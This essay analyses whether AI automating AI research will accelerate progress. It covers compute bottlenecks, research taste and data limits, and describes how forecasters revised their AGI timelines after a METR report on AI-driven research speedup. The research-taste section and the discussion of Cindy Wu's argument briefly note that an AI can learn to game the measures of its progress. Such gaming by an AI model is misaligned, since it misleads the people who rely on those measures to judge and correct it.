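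A different reply is that AI can help to produce more compute. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes two further loops, in which AI designs better chips and then, with robots, builds more of them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives a probability of about 80% that chip production alone could sustain accelerating progress. But building chip factories takes much longer than training models. If progress has to wait for new factories, the explosion may still happen, but closer to when the long view predicts.

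### Algorithms that only pay off at larger scale

Many algorithmic improvements help large training runs more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example using mixture of experts, a design in which only part of a model processes each piece of text. The design might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations but four times as efficient at 10^25. If a company discovers the method and then scales up, its estimate of software progress includes a gain it would not have seen with fixed compute, so the loop would look stronger than it is.

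Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version:

capability = training compute × the smaller of training compute and algorithmic efficiency

Once algorithmic efficiency exceeds training compute, better algorithms add nothing until the company can afford a larger run. Automated researchers could then develop many methods that nobody has enough chips to use. But the paper also suggests that researchers may have found so many scale-dependent methods because they expected compute to keep growing. With compute fixed, they would have more reason to look for methods that work at the current scale.

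Davidson thinks the bias is small because AI companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, which leaves training compute little time to grow between measurements. In another invented example, with a year between models, a company trains a 2026 model with 3 × 10^25 operations, and its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 to match it, an apparent gain of 3.3x. The company then uses the 2026 algorithms to train a model with only the 10^25 operations it used in 2025. The old algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match that model, so the gain at fixed compute is 2.5x.

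On a logarithmic scale, the second gain is about a quarter smaller. More frequent measurements should shrink the difference. Even a small bias of this kind could matter, because Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop's strength is within a factor of about two of the threshold.

### Parts of research that resist automation

AI will probably speed up some parts of model training much more than others. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Training then needs 55% of the original compute, an overall gain of 1.8x. Even if that stage came to need no compute, the gain couldn't exceed 2x until the other stage improved too. Cunningham and colleagues call this limited gain a growth spurt, and while it lasts it looks just like the start of a self-sustaining acceleration.

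A spurt can also end because there is little left to improve. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, the best possible version is only twice as fast. AI should help most with this kind of work because a computer can measure the improvement immediately, whereas finding a better design for the whole model takes large, expensive tests.

AI could also run out of improvements that it can find by itself. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a post about a model by Tom Cunningham, explains how research agents can work without people and still face diminishing returns. They find the easy improvements quickly and cheaply, then slow down, while people continue to find ones that the agents can't. A company would spend on agents first and then on people. The post criticizes many models of an intelligence explosion for avoiding this problem by assuming that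 AI takes over research completely.

The usual reply is that research judgement will improve along with everything else. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) tested how much this assumption matters by modifying the AI Futures Project's model. The new version splits research taste into two skills. One is knowing which results from small experiments will hold up in large ones. AI can learn this from repeated trials. The other is knowing whether a measured improvement makes an AI better in ways people care about. This is much harder to check, and an AI can learn to game the measurement.

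If both skills improve by three standard deviations (on the scale of differences between human researchers) for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, the model predicts AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything by June 2027. If the second skill, which is the hardest, improves by only half a standard deviation, the predicted date is February 2029. This sixfold slowdown delays the milestone by just 20 months because the other gains keep compounding.

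That is a problem for long timelines that rest only on slow progress in research taste. But the figure of half a standard deviation is an assumption, and a convinced sceptic would choose a lower one or deny that AI gains this skill at a steady rate. The model also assumes that compute grows by about 180% a year throughout, so it doesn't test whether the loop would continue without more chips.

### Automation that only sustains the old pace

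Research effort had to grow about threefold a year to keep software progress steady. Companies can't triple their staff every year for long, since they would soon need more researchers than exist. Naam argues that better AI may be necessary just to maintain the pace. On this view, AI replaces hiring as the source of extra effort, and its contribution can grow enormously without progress speeding up.

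For example, suppose a company stops hiring and its experiment compute stops growing. With Greenblatt's exponents, its labour uplift has to grow 7.4-fold every year to triple research effort. If uplift rose from 4x to 30x in a year, the company's models would be improving no faster than before, even though its staff would rightly report that AI had transformed their work.

Naam argued in September 2026 that there were no signs of acceleration. METR reported in November that Anthropic's pace had increased, which weakens that part of the argument, at least for one company and for tasks with clear goals. The report is not evidence against the prediction about later years. Anthropic was still hiring and buying chips in 2026, so AI added to growth from other sources. When those sources slow down, more of AI's contribution will go towards replacing them.

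Davidson's calculator suggests that an automated workforce could more than replace the human one. If compute keeps growing and each increase yields more and better AI researchers, the automated workforce will grow faster than the human one did. This depends on compute growth lasting until AI takes over the research. If growth slows first, perhaps because the economy can't pay for ever larger investments, automation would begin from a lower baseline.

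### Learning new skills

Today's models acquire most of their deeper skills in training. A model can reason much faster than a person, but a problem that requires an ability it lacks may have to wait for the next model. Suppose a line of research involves five discoveries, and each requires a new skill that researchers can develop only after the previous discovery. If a company releases a model every four months, the work takes at least 20 months, however fast each model reasons. People might finish sooner because they learn as they work.

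If this is right, AI could automate AI research and still be slow at the work that leads to new methods. Routine improvements would arrive quickly until they ran out. Forecasters could then infer little about AGI from the speedup, because AGI would depend on someone inventing a faster way for AI to learn, which nobody can predict by extending a trend.

Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that research agents will be good at measurable improvements and less good at breakthroughs of this kind. But they also describe how a narrow system trying to raise its benchmark scores could make such a breakthrough, for example by discovering an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while in use. A company running thousands of automated researchers would make many more attempts at this than people have so far. How much that helps depends on whether the discovery requires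 many attempts or a kind of insight that the models lack.

### Data from the wider world

AI research happens on computers, where results come back quickly. Most jobs aren't like this, and the data AI would need to learn them may not exist yet. ronbodkin quotes Tom Reed's argument that, for most fields other than coding, companies can get that data only by deploying AI throughout the economy. Progress would then depend on how fast hospitals, builders and governments adopt AI.

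Cunningham and colleagues allow for this possibility by separating narrow capability, which improves algorithms, from broad capability, which produces value in the economy. Only narrow capability has to improve for the loop to work, so algorithms could keep getting better at an accelerating rate while broad capability improves slowly for lack of data. Mathematics and software would advance very quickly, while much ordinary work would change far less. This would be a real acceleration without an early AGI, if AGI means AI that can do most economically valuable work.

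In reply, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI could help create the missing data by designing better practice environments for reinforcement learning. Davidson, in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), thinks that neither a lack of data nor AI that excels in the lab but fails outside it would stop an explosion. Simulated practice should work best where someone can define success. It is less clear how to simulate a negotiation or a building site well enough for the skill to transfer to real ones.

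Zhendong Zheng and Arjun Ramani argue that overall productivity depends on the slowest essential sectors, such as housing and energy, an argument *Five Hinge‑Questions* also summarises. Electricity and the internet each raised productivity a thousandfold in some sectors, yet added less than one percentage point to the annual growth of income per person in leading economies. This is a good reason to expect slow economic change even after AGI arrives, but a weaker reason to expect AGI itself to be late. An AI able to do most jobs would meet the definition of AGI before anyone had reorganised an industry around it. Slow growth would delay AGI mainly by limiting the money for chips or the data from deployment.

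### The next observation that could separate the views

Forecasters who accept a doubled pace today can still disagree about what it will be a year from now.

| View | Software progress at constant compute | Progress on work that is hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| The loop compounds and the gains spread | Keeps accelerating | Accelerates too, perhaps later |
| The loop compounds only for narrow skills | Keeps accelerating | Changes little |
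| AI or a new method gave a lasting but limited boost | Stays at its new, faster pace | May improve somewhat |
| Ideas get harder faster than AI improves | Slows towards the old pace | Changes little |

The overall pace isn't enough to tell these apart, because extra compute can produce the same pace as a stronger loop, as Todd suspected it might have done for Mythos. As another test, *Five Hinge‑Questions* proposes checking whether training runs of a given size take a quarter as long in mid-2027 as they did 18 months earlier. A reader objected that larger chip clusters could shorten training that much without any software acceleration.

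Davidson's calculation at fixed compute avoids this problem. Each year a company could train a model using its newest algorithms and the previous year's compute, then publish how much more efficient the algorithms were. If the annual gain rose from 2.5x to 4x and then to 10x, software progress would be accelerating with training compute held fixed. The company would also have to report its staff numbers and experiment compute, since growth in either could produce the same result. If experiment compute kept growing at its usual rate and the gains still rose, the compute-bottleneck argument would be much harder to defend. The evidence against it would be even stronger if compute growth slowed for a year and software progress didn't.

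Companies could also measure the loop more directly with trials like METR's pilot, which compared two generations of models. If the gain per ECI point rose from one generation to the next, the loop would be getting stronger even if overall progress hadn't yet changed.

Outsiders would find it hard to detect a modest change in pace. METR's confidence interval was so wide that an increase from 2x to 2.3x could easily be noise. An increase to 4x, or about 60 points a year, should be visible even in the public index. But a forecaster who expects AGI to need data from the wider world would learn little from it, because most of the tests in that index have answers that a computer can check. That forecaster would need to see AI progress accelerate on jobs where success is slow and difficult to judge.

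These observations would also give short-timeline forecasters less warning than they would like. In the compounding example, the difference between the two cases becomes obvious with the third doubling, which takes less than three months in one case and more than six in the other. By then, ten months have passed, and the next doubling would reach the two-month limit set by training time.

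## How forecasters changed their views in 2026

METR's report of 5 November 2026 was the first in which outsiders who had seen a leading company's internal data estimated how much AI was speeding up AI research. If this speedup is a good early test between short and long timelines, the report should have changed forecasters' views, especially those of forecasters who had thought such a result unlikely. Several forecasters shortened their timelines by years within two weeks. But some of them had already shortened their timelines in the spring because of other evidence, and the best-known forecasters with long timelines mostly kept them.

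### The revisions of spring 2026

In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both also moved their medians for AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks about a year and a half earlier. They made these changes mainly because new models had continued the fast growth in time horizon seen since 2024, and METR's revised version of the measure showed a steeper trend than the old one. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5.

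After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also reduced the length of the tasks he thought an Automated Coder would need to complete with 80% reliability, from three years of a person's work to one. Suppose the horizon starts at one hour and a working year has 2,000 hours. The old settings require 12.6 doublings of 5.5 months each, or 69 months. The new ones require 11 doublings of 4 months each, or 44 months. The shorter task length accounts for six to nine of the 25 months saved, depending on which doubling time applies. That change came from Kokotajlo's impression of one model, so someone less impressed could accept the same trend and shorten their timeline less.

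Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning over $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release, which was some evidence for shorter timelines. Kokotajlo and colleagues also gave a little weight to the views of AI company researchers who kept predicting automated AI research even sooner than Kokotajlo's group did.

Greenblatt also came to expect faster progress. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains that he had underestimated AI on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check. He had expected the time horizon on these tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it seemed to be about 20 times as long, and he thought well over 100 times was plausible. On tasks picked at random inside AI companies, the horizon was a third to half as long as on METR's. If the horizon on METR's tasks were ten hours,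 for example, it would be 200 hours on easily checked tasks but only three to five hours on a company's typical tasks. Greenblatt concluded that AI was further along than he had thought and more useful at a given level of capability, so it should also speed up research more that year. His forecast therefore already took the speedup into account, but he inferred the speedup from how well AI did on tasks.

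In August, when Lifland and colleagues began to forecast from coding uplift, their timelines became only slightly shorter.

### The AI Futures Project's November update

On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that METR's findings implied a 1.7x acceleration attributable to AI. This is about what AI would contribute to a doubling if it caused 80% of it and the effects of the different causes multiplied. Their August model had given less than a 4% chance of at least 1.7x by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive.

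In August, Kokotajlo had forecast a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. All the forecasters now thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They named METR's report as the biggest reason for the change.

Lifland's forecast changed more than Kokotajlo's. In August, Lifland's median date for the Automated Coder, a much lower bar than the researcher, was January 2030, so his date for the researcher must have come forward by more than two years. Kokotajlo's came forward by about a year. A forecaster who expects slower progress should change their forecast more after such a result, because they thought it less likely. But neither of them held the long view, so these changes show only that the speedup can distinguish a forecast of 2028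 from one in the early 2030s.

The group calculated that an acceleration of 1.7x put Anthropic five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The lead depends on how one converts overall progress into software progress. If software accounts for half of overall progress, as the scenario assumed, a 1.7x overall speedup requires a 2.4x speedup in software progress. The scenario reaches that speedup around January 2027, which would cut the lead to about two months.

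To date the Superhuman AI Researcher, Lifland and colleagues used several methods.

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much uplift each ECI point adds | July or December 2027 |
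| Davidson's simple model, if software progress can accelerate by itself | During 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that reach 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first method may be the hardest for a sceptic to dismiss, because it assumes no further acceleration. The milestone still arrives in 2027 if Anthropic keeps up the pace METR measured and research taste improves along with everything else. To reject that date, a sceptic has to deny at least one of these two assumptions.

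The third method uses records that Anthropic published in September. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), cites their main result, that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. If the share keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it will reach 50% in February 2027 and 100% a year later. If it follows an S-shaped curve through the same two points, it will pass 90% by February 2027 and 99% by about June. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates that Claude will lead research by mid-2027 and that research will plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. None of these extrapolations accounts for the possibility that the last tenth of the work is much harder to automate than the rest.

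The last method gives the earliest date but is the most fragile. It takes the 1.7x as given and discards every model run that doesn't match it. The remaining runs come from the extreme end of the August forecast, where AI was already unusually good at research. When the group also required an acceleration of 1.2x in May 2026, the predicted date moved later. Going from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months means the amount above 1x doubled about every 3.3 months. That is fast, but slower than in most runs that reach 1.7x.

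If something happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, the model may be wrong, in which case even its runs that match the observation are a poor guide to the future. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion. The 1.7x estimate could also be too high, since METR found an overall pace as low as 1.3x plausible.

As in August, the agreement between the methods is weaker support than it looks. This time there is an additional reason, which is that most of the methods depend on METR's report or on data from Anthropic.

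### Others who shortened their timelines

Cotra called METR's report the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. She wrote that, taken at face value, it pointed to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected, including in *AI 2027*.

Mowshowitz points out that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up overall progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. Under Greenblatt's formulas, an overall speedup of 1.7x requires a labour uplift of about 3.7x. This is close to the 4x uplift that he said in April would bring his date for the Automated Coder forward by almost three years. Models were stronger by November, so the same uplift should surprise him less, but the implied change in his forecast is still large.

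In an interview published on 16 November (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board, gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies don't slow down. In 2023, he had told Patel there was a 15% chance by 2030, and a 40% chance by 2040, of AI powerful enough to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures most of a star's energy. The milestones differ, but his new one-year probability is about twice his old seven-year one. METR's report can explain only part of the change, because AI also progressed during the three years between the interviews.

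The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *"I was seriously wrong"* (November 2026).

Patel changed his view more than most forecasters. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He cited METR's finding and OpenAI's report that its heaviest internal users of coding agents went from about $1,000 of use a day to over $7,000 during the summer. But he wrote much more about mathematics, where AI had gone from struggling with high school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

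He argues that AI research suits AI even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want understanding, so a long list of settled conjectures is worth less to them than one good new theory. AI companies mainly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or models smarter, which they can test. Many advances also combine ideas that already exist. Patel describes an AI researcher's view that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier.

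In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replied to readers, including Cindy Wu, who argued that the hard part of building AGI is defining a measure of progress that AI can't game and collecting the data to go with it. Patel answered that researchers already have such measures, including pretraining loss. He also cited a study he had helped fund, which found that better data had improved pretraining more than better model designs had since 2019. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering text and generating synthetic examples, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields.

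The study addresses the worry about pretraining data better than the worry about measures. It measures loss, and a company that had optimised only for loss could have missed the gains from GPT-4o to o3.

These revisions are not independent. Cotra thanked Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for their comments. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, helped Patel with his essay. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, the statistician Olle Häggström (2026) wrote that Christiano's interview gave him another reason to shorten his timelines. If five people change their forecasts because they read the same report and one another's work, their new forecasts provide little more evidence than the report does.

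### How far the report should have moved them

As an illustration, suppose a 1.7x speedup by November 2026 has a 4% chance under the short view, roughly the upper limit from Kokotajlo's model, and a 0.5% chance under the long view. The likelihood ratio is 4 ÷ 0.5, or 8. A forecaster who started at even odds and then saw that speedup would give the short view an 89% chance.

But forecasters did not observe the speedup. They observed a report of one, and the report could be wrong. METR might have mistaken the effect of new training methods or extra experiment compute for help from AI. Assume that a real speedup always leads to such a report, and that METR would also produce one 5% of the time when there was no such speedup:

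P(report | view) = P(speedup | view) + (1 − P(speedup | view)) × 0.05

This gives a probability of 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.05, or 8.8%, on the short view and 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.05, or 5.5%, on the long view. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.6, so someone who started at even odds would move to 62% for the short view.

| Chance of such a report without the speedup | Likelihood ratio | Short view afterwards, starting from 50% | Starting from 25% |
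|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 89% | 73% |
| 0.5% | 4.5 | 82% | 60% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 77% | 53% |
| 5% | 1.6 | 62% | 35% |
| 10% | 1.3 | 57% | 30% |

Even a small chance of error matters because the speedup was so unlikely on both views. If the error rate is 5%, someone who expects short timelines should give a 45% chance that a reported speedup is real, and someone who expects long timelines only 9%. The two could therefore reason correctly from the same report and disagree about how likely it is to be right.

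A 5% error rate is not especially pessimistic. METR's estimates of the change in pace depended heavily on the method of analysis, and its figure for AI's share was a guess. METR's staff saw the redacted evidence, so they could reasonably use a lower rate than their readers. Brinsa complained that the public got the verdict without that evidence. People who know METR's staff and trust their judgement can justifiably revise their views more than people who have only the published report.

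A second investigation would help a lot if its errors were independent of the first's. Suppose another team found the same speedup at OpenAI, and that either both companies had sped up or neither had. The chance that both reports were false would be 0.25%. The likelihood ratio would rise to 5.7, and a 50% probability would rise to 85%.

The 0.5% is the less certain input, since it is invented. Forecasters with long timelines seldom published a probability in advance. The nearest figure is the superforecasters' 8% for a tripled pace before 2029, which is a different event. If forecasters with long timelines had given 1.7x a 2% chance, the ratio would be 2 without measurement error and 1.3 with it. If they had given it 4%, the report would favour neither view, however accurate the measurement.

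### Forecasters who kept long timelines

Some people who doubt that AGI is near had expected a large speedup anyway. In October, before METR's report, Nathan Lambert wrote in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026) that models would be superhuman at engineering for large clusters of chips within a few years. He expected this to make experiments far easier to run, but not to change the nature of the models much. He also expected good ideas to become more valuable as engineering became less of a constraint. METR's report describes much the kind of acceleration he predicted, so he could accept it without changing his mind.

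Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan took a similar position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on the same day as the AI Futures Project's update. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this ends in superintelligence. They argue that AI's effects will be limited less by its capabilities than by how quickly people and organisations change. They also describe a growing gap between AI's performance on easily verified work and on open-ended work. A doubled pace at Anthropic on well-specified tasks isn't very surprising on their view, so it is a poor test of whether they are right.

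Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, discussed timelines with Kokotajlo on 27 November in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. He gives a 10% to 20% chance that, within about three years, AI will improve itself fast enough to make years of progress in months with roughly fixed computing power and data. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to show that such a feedback loop would continue through many orders of magnitude of improvement. The two agreed that their probabilities weren't hugely different and that society needs a serious plan either way.

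The speedup could have worked as a test even though they still disagree, because two forecasters who accept the same likelihood ratio keep the same ratio between their odds. A probability of 20% after the report could have risen from 14% if the likelihood ratio was 1.6, or from 3% if it was 8. Erdil hadn't published a figure for this question just before the report, so nobody can tell how much it changed his view. When he appeared on Patel's podcast in spring 2025, Patel described Erdil's timeline as 2045 or later and said Erdil didn't think an intelligence explosion was plausible. Erdil's view has evidently changed since then, though not necessarily because of METR.

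Erdil's predictions for 2027 will be easier to score. He expects AI that can beat any game on Steam, a large online video game store, and AI that can control robots to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Both go beyond AI research, so they would help show whether gains there spread to other skills. But success would be only weak evidence against his median of 2040, since he already expects it.

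Mowshowitz changed his views little because he had already updated them, and he was surprised that others were surprised. About six weeks earlier, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speedup at 1.5x or more, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that forecasters were mostly making up for earlier failures to update. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 not far below 50%, and worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

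He has a point about the benchmark trend, most of which was public before November. Forecasters who had already accounted for Anthropic's figures should have changed their views only in response to what METR added. METR mainly checked those figures as an outside party and judged that AI caused most of the acceleration, though readers can't verify that judgement.

New evidence on research taste, published ten days after the AI Futures Project's update, pointed the other way. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models for METR, including on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes these tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI capabilities, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models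 graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kapoor said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and welcomed METR's move towards using such tasks.

A Superhuman AI Researcher would have to be very good at designing tests, so a complete failure at this task is less likely if that milestone is a year away than if it is ten years away. But the failure is only moderate evidence for a later date, because AI companies have stronger unreleased models, test design is a small part of research, and AI's performance on a task can rise quickly once it begins to succeed at all. If the models still produce nothing useful in mid-2027, that will be much stronger evidence against forecasts that place the milestone in that year.

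### Whether the speedup came first

Other observations had moved forecasts in 2026 before the speedup did. In April, the AI Futures Project made its dates about 18 months earlier because of the time horizon. Patel's views had been changing for three months by the time he wrote, and mathematics was a major reason.

| Observation | When it moved forecasts | Who can check it | How a long-timeline forecaster can accept it |
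|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | April 2026 | METR and other outside testers | Real work is messier than the test tasks |
| Revenue | April 2026, as supporting evidence | Anyone, once companies publish it | Useful products don't require AGI |
| Mathematics | Autumn 2026 | Anyone who can check a proof | Proofs are much easier to verify than most work |
| Speedup of AI research | November 2026 | A few people with a company's permission | It has other causes, or it won't last |

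Forecasters relied on the time horizon for so long because it was available early and to outsiders. It divides the two sides less than it seems to, since both could expect the doublings to continue. They disagree mainly about how long a horizon AI needs, and Kokotajlo, for example, changed his answer from three years to one. The horizon is also getting harder to measure. METR timed people on its original tasks, but the new version includes tasks that it estimates would take people far longer. By Greenblatt's figures, the horizon also differs 40- to 60-fold between easily checked tasks and a company's ordinary ones, so one number can't summarize it.

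Revenue is easier to observe and harder to inflate than a staff survey, since customers have to pay. But it also depends on prices, competition and how quickly businesses adopt new tools. Todd asked in the spring whether Anthropic could keep growing about tenfold a year once it earned most of the industry's revenue. By November, Patel was asking Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled. A forecaster with short timelines can answer that companies keep their best models for internal use, or that sales lag behind capability. One with long timelines would say that the gains aren't spreading beyond tasks with clear answers. Slower growth slightly favours the long-timelines explanation, but both remain plausible.

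Mathematics is the easiest of the four to verify, because a computer can check a proof line by line. AI's results there also challenged sceptics who had said AI could only recombine stored solutions, as Ruthenis had argued when he asked for a new field of science. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, replies that there is very little evidence so far of AI asking powerful questions or founding new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. They can both be right, so the results' relevance to AGI depends on whether AI research resembles proving theorems, which the speedup measures more directly than mathematics can.

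In April, Anthropic published its staff's estimate of a 4x speedup, but Greenblatt didn't believe it, so it didn't shorten his timelines. The speedup began to influence forecasters only in November, after people outside the company had examined its data. If METR had done the same work in April, it would probably have found a much smaller speedup, since the AI Futures Project's own estimate for May was about 1.2x. But accurate monthly measurements from then on would have shown the speedup growing, and forecasters could have started revising their dates in the summer.
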